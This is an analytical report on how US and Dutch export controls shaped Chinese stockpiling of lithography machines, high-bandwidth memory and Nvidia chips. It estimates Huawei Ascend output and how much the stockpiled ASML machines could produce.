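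The detailed codes were of limited help because about 92 per cent of Korean chip exports to China already fell under some control-list entry. Most of those entries have nothing to do with AI, and Kim and Cho could not find a matching product code for 3A090, the entry that covers AI chips. Matching product codes to the control list made their estimate for memory larger and their estimate for all chips smaller. Still, Korean chip sales fell while tool sales surged, so a general boom in Chinese electronics is unlikely to explain the surge. The cause was specific to tools, whether it was fear of losing access to them or the construction of factories that needed them.

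### What belongs to the controls

The evidence that the controls changed Chinese buying is strongest for the timing of purchases and the choice of machine. Only the Dutch deadline explains why Chinese buyers switched from ASML's newer immersion machines to the older model after 2023. The Japanese customs records and the House Select Committee's figures indicate that the controls also moved sales from listed companies to unlisted ones.

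How much the controls added to the total is far less certain. The Joint Research Centre's lower estimate, 37 per cent, would be worth about $6 billion a year. The five big toolmakers' revenue from China rose by about $15 billion between 2022 and 2024, so the controls might account for about two-fifths of the increase. The two figures cover different companies and years, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

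The estimate could be too high because it includes old orders that ASML was finally filling and machines that customers elsewhere had not wanted. It could also be too low because the model includes in the normal trend both the stockpiling of tools that no rule yet covered and the demand from extra factories that China built in response to the controls.

This evidence does not show that the controls caused the remaining three-fifths or so of the surge. Most of it probably reflects an expansion that China had planned since 2015, helped by a slump elsewhere that left toolmakers with machines to sell. Customs records give the month in which a machine crossed the border. To distinguish purchases rushed because of the controls from those already planned, economists would need the order dates, which only the toolmakers and their customers have.

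## What happened when the restricted goods were chips and memory?

Chips and memory are easier to trace than chipmaking machines. Nvidia's and Huawei's published accounts reveal some of the purchases, and engineers can open an accelerator to see who made its parts. Buyers also use these goods up within a year or two, so analysts can already estimate what the stockpiles produced.

### Huawei before September 2020

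The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei-designed chips. BIS ended this on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's designs. TSMC could finish the chips it had already started and deliver them until 14 September. Huawei therefore had a year in which it could anticipate tighter controls, then four months before a fixed deadline.

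Huawei had begun to stock up before there was a deadline. Its inventories grew by 73 per cent in 2019, from 96.5 billion to 167.4 billion yuan (about $24 billion), according to its annual report. The figure includes finished phones and network equipment, so the chip stockpile was smaller.

Huawei's stock of chips lasted longer in some parts of the company than in others. In 2021, revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by half, while revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7 per cent. The sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in late 2020 explains part of the fall in consumer revenue. Phones also used up chips faster than base stations, which sell in far smaller numbers. Huawei had shipped 240 million phones in 2019, each with its own processor, and even a large stock would not last long at that rate.

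### Orders for the A800 and H800

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China, which were versions of its chips with slower connections. Those chips seemed at risk too by June 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington was considering tighter limits. In August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery that year, about 100,000 A800s, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. At the A800's price, the second order would be about 400,000 chips, or fewer if it included the more expensive H800.

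The October 2023 rule should have given buyers 31 days before it took effect, but after only six the US government told Nvidia that the rule applied to its data-centre chips immediately. Nvidia could not deliver the 2024 orders without licences it was unlikely to get. Nvidia chips were also scarce worldwide in 2023, which limited how many Chinese buyers could get before the rule applied.

### The memory rush of 2024

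Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had much longer to prepare. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, but the plan had been in the news since the summer. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, an interview with Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the warning at nine months. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

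Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million memory stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. At $15 a gigabyte, the price that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would cost about $3.1 billion.

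Samsung must already have had December's 7 million stacks in storage or in production when they were ordered, because Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator that uses it. Patel and colleagues say Samsung had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western accelerators, which would have left it with spare memory and few other customers. The total is probably more reliable than the figure for December alone, since Epoch AI dates the stockpiling no more precisely than the last few months of 2024.

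Much of this memory reached Huawei, although Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to the company after the 2020 rules. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold the stacks to other Chinese customers, which passed them on to Huawei. Until December 2024, no country-wide control stopped those customers from buying.

### Dies that TSMC was not allowed to make for Huawei

Huawei also built a big stockpile of logic dies, but no deadline prompted this one. US export controls had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs without a licence since 2020. Epoch AI says Huawei got round this in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company Epoch AI describes as a shell. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

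Patel and colleagues estimate the total at more than 2.9 million dies, or about $170 each. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses one die and the newer 910C uses two. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and just over a million 910Cs.

The physical evidence supports the story, though not the exact number. The research firm TechInsights took apart a 910C and found TSMC dies alongside older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after an earlier teardown found a TSMC die in a 910B. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei still obtained networking chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies in 2025.

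Shorter notice would not have prevented these purchases, because they depended on TSMC not knowing, or not finding out, whose design it was making.

### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

Huawei does not publish the number, and the outside estimates differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 at most | "Production capacity" for Ascend chips |
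| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 others |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends |

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the official figure in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes him as saying that Huawei's "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". The Bloomberg figure is inferred from Bloomberg's report, cited by Particle.news, that Huawei wanted to double 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026.

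Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could make from start to finish. If so, his figure leaves out every accelerator built around a TSMC die. Huawei would need about 1.5 million dies to reach SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025, and it needed a little over half a million for the 507,000 Ascends, mostly 910Bs, that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024. The 2.9 million TSMC dies Huawei had stockpiled could have supplied both years, with almost a third left over to cover failures.

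That reading would explain most of the gap, but it is a guess about what Kessler meant. Even under that reading, Patel and colleagues would reject his number, which they call "significantly off the mark". They expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The reading also doesn't explain why Bloomberg's figure for the 910C is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI's model starts from the same 13 million memory stacks as SemiAnalysis's, so the close match between their estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

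Dies were plentiful, so the supply of memory limited production. Epoch AI gives enough detail to trace the stockpile from purchase to finished product, assuming that 80 per cent of the memory stacks went to Huawei and that a fifth were lost in packaging.

| | Millions of 16 GB stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| In 300,000 finished 910Bs (4 each) | −1.2 |
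| In 610,000 finished 910Cs (8 each) | −4.9 |
| Lost in packaging | −1.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The finished chips in the table include some from late 2024. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs after further packaging losses.

These numbers show roughly how much a month's delay can matter. If Samsung did ship 7 million stacks in December 2024, and Huawei got 80 per cent of them, Huawei's share would have supplied about 560,000 finished 910Cs, which is most of the 910Cs that either analysis attributes to 2025. If BIS had enforced the rule the day it announced it, Huawei might have had the dies for these accelerators but no memory for them.

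In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to begin within months. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 unless it obtained more foreign memory. Output did not fall, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, nearly twice the 2025 figure.

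The forecast for Chinese memory was close, since Epoch AI attributes only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips to domestic HBM. The rest come from leftover stock, smuggled memory and, above all, a new model without HBM. Huawei planned 750,000 chips of this model, probably using the slower memory found in phones and laptops. These chips can read data only half as fast as a 910C, so Huawei coped less well than the number of chips alone would suggest.

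### From the H20 to the H200

In early 2025 Chinese companies were buying heavily from Nvidia again. Reuters relayed a report that they had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. At a typical price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, that would be 1.1 to 1.3 million chips. The press had reported in January that officials were considering a ban, but DeepSeek's models had also just become popular, and cloud companies needed chips to run them.

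This time the US government gave no grace period when it told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia had by then sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter, or roughly 300,000 to 400,000 chips. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, which left it with much of what buyers had tried to stockpile. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply commitments it could no longer use.

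In July 2025 the US government reversed its policy and said it would license H20 exports. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell several hundred thousand from existing stock. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying, and Nvidia's H20 sales between August and October were only about $50 million. Patel and colleagues thought Beijing would stop discouraging purchases once Huawei ran out of memory, or that it might be holding out for a better chip.

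In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, with shipments passing through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Press reports at the time said White House officials had concluded that a Huawei system of 384 Ascends performed as well as Nvidia's system of 72 leading chips. The House China Select Committee (2025), which also collected the toolmakers' sales figures, raised these assessments in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Estimates of Huawei's output were by then being used to argue for selling to China, whereas in June Kessler had cited a low estimate as evidence that the controls worked.

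Beijing let in almost none of Nvidia's H200 chips for eight months. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running them. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a republished Reuters story, collects these reports.

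ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. In most cases that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

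By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. An H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100, so the waiting chips had about two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

Nvidia's sales seem too low to account for the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At around $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would have brought in $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China or the sources' number is too high. Sales of 80,000 chips would be consistent with deliveries of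 10,000 each to several companies.

The companies themselves clearly wanted more chips. By late October a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Chips normally lose value in storage, but a shortage can push their price up instead.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful workstation card that needs no licence, at about $11,400 each. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) cites a source who said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. That would cut the $35 billion order to between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion. Buyers who expect rationing have reason to request more than they need, so orders are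 a poor measure of demand or stockpiling.

Beijing rationed the H200 even as officials in Washington tried to speed up sales. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. That would also explain why Beijing treats tools and chips differently, since imported lithography machines help SMIC make more processors while imported H200s take customers away from Huawei.

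On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia can afford to stop, because the Chinese sales made up about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, which it reported as $107.6 billion. At the start of December 2026, Washington was willing to license the H200, Nvidia was no longer shipping it to China, and Beijing had not approved large-scale imports of the chips already in Hong Kong.

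### What the 2026 import figures can show

China's imports of all goods reached $307 billion in October 2026, about $91 billion more than a year earlier. Imports rose by 42 per cent in dollars and, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026), by 34.7 per cent in yuan. The figures differ only because the yuan had strengthened. Analysts at China International Capital Corporation, cited by Yicai Global, say energy contributed most to the increase, because conflict in the Middle East had raised prices. Nvidia's licensed sales, at about $0.8 billion a month, would account for less than 1 per cent of the increase.

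Figures for chips alone would have to be adjusted for price changes. An economist quoted in Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026) says the AI investment boom is still pushing up the prices of chips and other components. The value of China's exports of memory components rose by 132.5 per cent in the first ten months of the year. If import prices have nearly doubled, as the average price of China's chip exports has, companies could be paying far more for imported chips without adding to their stocks.

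Counting chips avoids the price problem, but customs officers count a sensor chip worth a few cents and a stack of HBM as one item each. In 2024 China imported about 549 billion chips for $386 billion. The 7 million stacks that Samsung is thought to have shipped that December would have added about 5 per cent to the value of an average month's imports but less than 0.02 per cent to the number of chips. An accelerator that arrives inside a server may not be counted as a chip, because customs classes the server as a computer. Analysts could detect the memory rush because they counted one product from one supplier, and detecting a new rush for chips would require the same sort of count.

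## What can the stockpiled machines produce, and for how long?

The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a research group that wants to ban all sales of immersion machines to China, estimated in September 2026 that 343 of them had been delivered there since 2012. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) and Banasiak's *Liczby nie kłamią. Chiny zrobiły zapasy przed sankcjami* (2026) break the total down by model, but they disagree about one model.

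| Model | Machines |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | about 270 |
| NXT:2050i | about 22 |
| NXT:2000i (WinFuture) or NXT:2100i (Banasiak) | 6 |
| Older models | about 45 |

The 28 newer machines can also make 7 nm chips, so about 298 of the 343 machines can make them. The count covers only Chinese-owned companies and leaves out Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. It includes every machine delivered, and nobody has confirmed how many still run.

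CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. That is about €65 million each, a plausible price for an older model. By that estimate, two-thirds of China's NXT:1980i machines arrived in those two years, after Dutch controls had cut off the newer models.

ASML publishes the number of immersion machines it sells worldwide (129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025) and China's share of its revenue, but not the number of immersion machines that go to China, so its accounts do not allow a direct check. The CTS figure for 2024 matches 70 per cent of 129, so it probably relies on the sales data in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* and doesn't independently confirm them. The figure for 2025 is less certain because the committee's machine counts stop in 2024.

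### From machines to working dies

Fedasiuk and Torres, both at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated in April 2026 what the 2024 purchases alone could produce, starting from the same 90 machines. Most of these can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, and a machine running at that rate for all 8,760 hours of the year would make about 2.4 million exposures. They conclude that the 90 machines "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts", meaning wafers that enter production.

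They don't show how they get from exposures to wafers. If the machines never stopped, they would make 216 million exposures a year. Dividing that by the 80 or so lithography steps of a 7 nm chip gives 2.7 million wafers. The number of working dies then depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and how many of them work:

working dies = exposures per year ÷ immersion exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield

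Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the numbers needed, so the rest of this calculation uses assumed ones.

No factory runs its machines at full speed all year. The machines stop for maintenance, sit idle when no wafers are ready, and slow down for layers that need more light or more careful alignment. Suppose they achieve 60 per cent of their maximum output.

Only some lithography steps need an immersion machine. About a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion exposures each, or 24 to 48 in total. Immersion machines also print some less demanding layers, with one exposure each, and dry machines print the rest. Fifty immersion exposures per wafer is a reasonable middle estimate.

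A die of 650 square millimetres would be four-fifths the size of an Nvidia H100's. About 80 complete dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. Suppose that 40 per cent of them work.

The table applies these assumptions in sequence to the 90 machines. The last two columns show how the final answer changes if only one assumption varies.

| Step | Assumption | Result so far | Range tried | Working dies per year |
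|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures if machines never stop | 2.4 million each | 216 million exposures | | |
| Share of that ceiling achieved | 60% | 130 million exposures | 40–80% | 55–111 million |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 | 2.6 million wafers | 30–80 | 52–138 million |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 207 million dies | 63–110 | 65–114 million |
| Yield | 40% | 83 million working dies | 20–60% | 41–124 million |

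Yield matters most, since the answer triples between the lowest and the highest value. The number of immersion exposures comes close behind.

Under any of these assumptions, the stockpiled machines could far exceed Huawei's reported 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies. With the middle values, two machines could print that many. With every assumption at its most pessimistic, the 90 machines would still produce about 14 million working dies a year, and 11 of them would be enough to meet Huawei's target.

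The share of the machines' time that goes to AI accelerators affects the estimate far more than any other assumption, but Fedasiuk and Torres leave it out. According to Banasiak, the largest buyers were SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. CXMT and YMTC make memory, and SMIC also makes phone processors and many ordinary chips. If 2 per cent of the 90 machines' time went to accelerators, Huawei would have about 1.7 million dies, roughly its target.

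Fedasiuk and Torres are therefore right that China has enough immersion machines for Huawei's plans. But it has so many to spare that their number is little help in predicting how many accelerators Huawei will make. They also put China's current output at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. A shortage of these machines can't be the main reason for a gap that large, given how many China has.

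### What the extra exposures cost

The table treats yield and the number of exposures as separate, but each extra exposure is another chance to ruin a die. Suppose that each one leaves 98.2 per cent of the dies intact and that nothing else goes wrong. After 50 exposures, 40 per cent of the dies still work:

0.982⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

After 80 exposures, only 23 per cent of the dies work. The wafer also takes 60 per cent more machine time than it would with 50 exposures, so the same machines produce nearly two-thirds fewer working dies. A small improvement in each exposure raises the yield substantially. If each one left 99 per cent of the dies intact, the yield after 50 would be 61 per cent.

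Much of the damage comes from overlay error, the misalignment between one pattern and the next. Successive patterns printed by two different NXT:1980i machines line up to within 2.5 nm, according to WinFuture. That is accurate enough to make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, but it leaves little margin for error if a machine drifts out of adjustment.

Die size also affects yield, which makes published figures hard to compare. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, a process that yields 40 per cent of 650 mm² dies would yield about 86 per cent of dies a sixth as large. SMIC could therefore make phone processors at a good yield on the same production line where most accelerator dies are defective. Accelerator designers can recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty part of a die and selling it as a slower chip.

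The estimate that SMIC's 5 nm chips cost 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's presumably refers to processed wafers, because a yield as low as 20 per cent would by itself raise the cost of a working die by much more than that. If TSMC's yield were 80 per cent (an illustrative figure), each working die from SMIC would cost nearly six times as much as one from TSMC.

Paying six times as much for logic dies would ruin an ordinary chipmaker. It is less of an obstacle for AI accelerators, because logic dies make up only 13 to 14 per cent of what the big American designers spend on components. If Huawei's costs were divided in the same way, the more expensive dies would raise its component bill by about two-thirds. Huawei may well accept that, because it can't buy from TSMC and its government is determined to have a domestic supply.

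Production at 5 nm would not use up the machines either. Huawei would need six of them to make 1.6 million dies a year, assuming 80 immersion exposures per wafer and a 20 per cent yield.

Intel's and TSMC's experience with multi-patterning suggests how much SMIC's yields might improve. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* points to Intel, whose "disastrous" 10 nm process showed how expensive the technique can be. But TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018 and sold them in large numbers, so multi-patterning does not necessarily mean low yields. SMIC has been selling 7 nm chips since 2022 and has had several years to learn, though with less help from foreign suppliers than Intel or TSMC had.

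### Why memory runs short first

Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would be enough to start packaging 800,000 Ascend 910Cs. At eight HBM stacks each, they would need 6.4 million stacks.

The roughly 2.8 million HBM stacks left in Huawei's stockpile, plus the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT, would be enough for 600,000 accelerators. That would leave 400,000 logic dies, a quarter of the target, without memory. Smuggled HBM and Huawei's new model without HBM can fill part of the gap. But the memory supply keeps Huawei below its target for dies, while the immersion machines could print many times that number.

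CXMT is among the largest buyers of lithography machines, so a lack of them is not the only constraint on its HBM production. To make HBM, a company first produces ordinary DRAM dies, then thins them, makes vertical connections through each one, and bonds them into a stack. Each step can spoil the whole stack. For example, if each of eight layers bonded correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 66 per cent of the stacks would work.

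CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have prioritized HBM, which has left ordinary memory scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. CXMT's revenue nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2025, to 32 billion yuan, according to Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. Every wafer CXMT uses to learn how to make HBM is one it can't sell as ordinary DRAM at high prices, though Beijing may want it to make HBM anyway.

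Packaging comes last, so a 910C that fails at this stage may waste two good dies and eight good memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail, which would reduce 800,000 packages to 640,000 finished accelerators, and 600,000 to 480,000. More immersion machines would not help, because the wiring that connects the parts is far coarser than the wiring on a chip.

Even a logic factory needs much more than lithography. Multi-patterning also requires etching, deposition and measuring tools, many of which China buys from American companies. Those companies' sales to restricted Chinese buyers have fallen sharply. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese-made equipment accounts for only 15 to 30 per cent of the tools in the country's factories. A chipmaker with plenty of immersion machines could still be short of the tools it needs to detect defects.

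Memory looks like a tighter limit than logic for 2026, although Fedasiuk and Torres rank logic as China's hardest bottleneck. Huawei's target for 2026 is lower than the roughly 2.5 million Ascend dies that SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC to make in 2025 alone, and Huawei may have set it lower because other parts are scarce. Logic could become the tighter limit later if CXMT learns to make HBM in volume and Huawei needs chips that compete with those made on 3 nm or 2 nm. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is still expanding its Beijing plants for 7 nm and 14 nm chips.

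### Three years of expansion

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough of ASML's DUV machines to cover about three years of expansion. *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (自由時報, 2026) and *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (Dexter, 2026) relay the report. The Polish site Benchmark.pl described a three-year stock in October, probably based on the same report.

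The three-year figure means that the two companies could equip the factories they plan to build until about the autumn of 2029 without buying another machine from ASML. The machines will last much longer than that, so existing factories would keep producing, but the companies would need another supplier to grow. A ban on sales in 2027 might therefore have little effect on their output before the end of the decade.

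A rough calculation suggests that Chinese companies have enough machines for such a reserve. Jiemian reports that a single YMTC factory could reach 100,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needed 20 immersion exposures, probably an overestimate for flash memory, and each machine ran at the 60 per cent assumed earlier, the factory would need 17 machines. Chinese companies bought about ten times as many in 2024 and 2025.

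CXMT's plans are larger. It is preparing a factory in Shanghai two to three times the size of its headquarters site in Hefei and aims to open it in 2027. DRAM also needs more immersion lithography than flash memory, so CXMT presumably holds most of the reserve.

The reserve's safety depends on where the machines are. A sales ban could stop those still on order but not those already in China. ASML's sales in China were weak in the first half of 2026, so either the companies received most of the machines in the two years before, or many had yet to arrive when the Financial Times published its report. Machines delivered but still in their crates are safer than those on order but less safe than installed ones, because ASML's engineers normally install them.

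The reserve also covers only lithography machines. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC built its first two production phases in Wuhan largely with Western equipment, and that the third will test whether Chinese tools can make advanced flash memory in volume. It says the Entity List cut YMTC off from "the likes of ASML" in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report and with the House committee's finding that YMTC remained a major customer of all five toolmakers. The listing restricted American tools much more than Dutch ones. YMTC could therefore have three years' worth of lithography machines and still struggle to get the etching tools it needs alongside them.

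The report mentions no comparable reserve at SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies. SMIC has less need for one, at least for accelerators, because a handful of its existing machines could print all the dies Huawei wants.

### How long the machines stay accurate

If ASML stopped its regular maintenance of the machines in China, they would deteriorate sharply within a year, according to unnamed sources cited in a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) summarises the report.

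Deterioration would reduce the output of advanced chips long before the machines stopped working. In the earlier example, each exposure left 98.2 per cent of the dies intact. If poorer alignment reduced that to 97 per cent, the yield after 50 exposures would fall from 40 to 22 per cent. SMIC would lose almost half its working 7 nm dies even with every machine running at full speed. A factory making 28 nm chips needs far fewer exposures and can tolerate larger errors, so its yield might barely change.

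Some restrictions on servicing already apply. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML may carry out basic maintenance but may not make upgrades that improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits. It also reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most of the machines in China, but not with American spare parts. That matters because ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a California company.

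@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography, argues in *Lithography War* that if ASML left, Chinese companies would instead service the machines themselves and take them apart to learn how they work. The engineer says the machines generate technical data that ASML uses to improve its designs but that the factories running them can't see. Chinese factories therefore currently lack some of the information needed to maintain the machines they own.

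Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. Chinese engineers working without ASML's data would probably make mistakes at first, and yields would suffer. But with about 298 machines capable of 7 nm work, their employers could dismantle some for parts and study. If Huawei's dies need two to 11 machines, SMIC could lose a large part of its fleet and still make them, provided it kept its best machines for that work and could keep them aligned. Losing machines would hurt memory makers and producers of ordinary chips more, because they need so many.

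Chinese factories already rely on independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, to upgrade their older machines. Some of the parts come from machines dismantled outside China, according to Tom's Hardware. Better stages and sensors reduce overlay error, which raises the yield without changing the light or the lens. By the same arithmetic as before, a factory that raised the yield of each exposure from 98.2 to 99 per cent would get 50 per cent more working dies from the machines it already has, without needing an export licence for a new one.

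BIS tried to limit such improvements in December 2024 by restricting software that could adapt older DUV machines for multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres call the restriction a meaningful but insufficient obstacle, because Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines.

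## Do the controls speed up China's own toolmaking?

Chinese factories can also replace foreign machines with Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35 per cent of the tools that the country's chip factories installed in 2025, up from about 25 per cent in 2024, according to Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). Critics of the controls attribute much of this growth to them, because a chipmaker that can't count on foreign tools has a reason to buy domestic ones. Defenders answer that China was already paying to build a tool industry and would have continued without the controls.

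### How large is the Chinese share?

China's toolmakers look much smaller when measured by worldwide sales. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by Dohmen and Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the Chinese share at about a tenth for etching and deposition tools and close to zero for lithography. China's semiconductor industry association gives much higher figures, but those are shares of purchases by factories in China (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

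The middle column of the table converts the first kind of figure into the second, assuming that Chinese toolmakers sell only in China and that China accounts for a third of world spending, which was its share of ASML's system sales in 2025.

| Tool type | Share of world sales (CSET) | Implied share of sales in China | Share of Chinese factories' purchases (industry association) |
|---|---|---|---|
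| Polishing | 12.6% | about 38% | |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | about 31% | over 40% (etching only) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | about 29% | over 40% |
| Measurement | | | 25% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | about 0.6% | 18% |

For etching and deposition, the conversion removes most of the difference. Lower prices for Chinese machines may explain the rest, if such a price gap exists and the association counts machines while CSET counts money.

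For lithography, the two figures still differ by a factor of 30. For both to be right, the average Chinese machine would have to cost about 3 per cent as much as the average foreign one. That is possible, because most of the 18 per cent are simple machines for older chips and packaging. CSET may also count packaging machines in another category.

Wang describes the 35 per cent as a share of installed tools, while Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of purchases. It can hardly be a share of all the machines in use, because that share changes more slowly than the share of new ones. Even if a year's purchases enlarged the stock of machines by a fifth, 85 per cent of them would have had to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the stock from 25 to 35 per cent. The Chinese share of machines in use is probably still well below 35 per cent.

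Chinese companies made their biggest market share gain of 2025 in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Their share of world implanter sales rose by 2.8 percentage points, after falling over the previous five years. Their share of deposition tool sales rose by 2.4 points. But they lost market share in every major type of tool for assembling, testing and packaging finished chips.

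### Home-built immersion machines

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group started producing immersion lithography machines in 2026, according to Potkin (2026). Two state-owned shareholders founded the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Some of its engineers came from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei.

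Aishengna planned about five lithography machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company had delivered the first five by the end of July, and that chipmakers were checking whether they worked reliably in a factory. The Financial Times later reported a target of 12 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). That report names Yuliangsheng as the maker, but the two companies share an address, so both figures may refer to the same programme.

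ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need about 15 years to match the number of 7 nm-capable machines that Chinese companies have already bought from ASML. But making Huawei's accelerators takes only a handful of machines, so even this small output could matter for AI if the machines were good enough.

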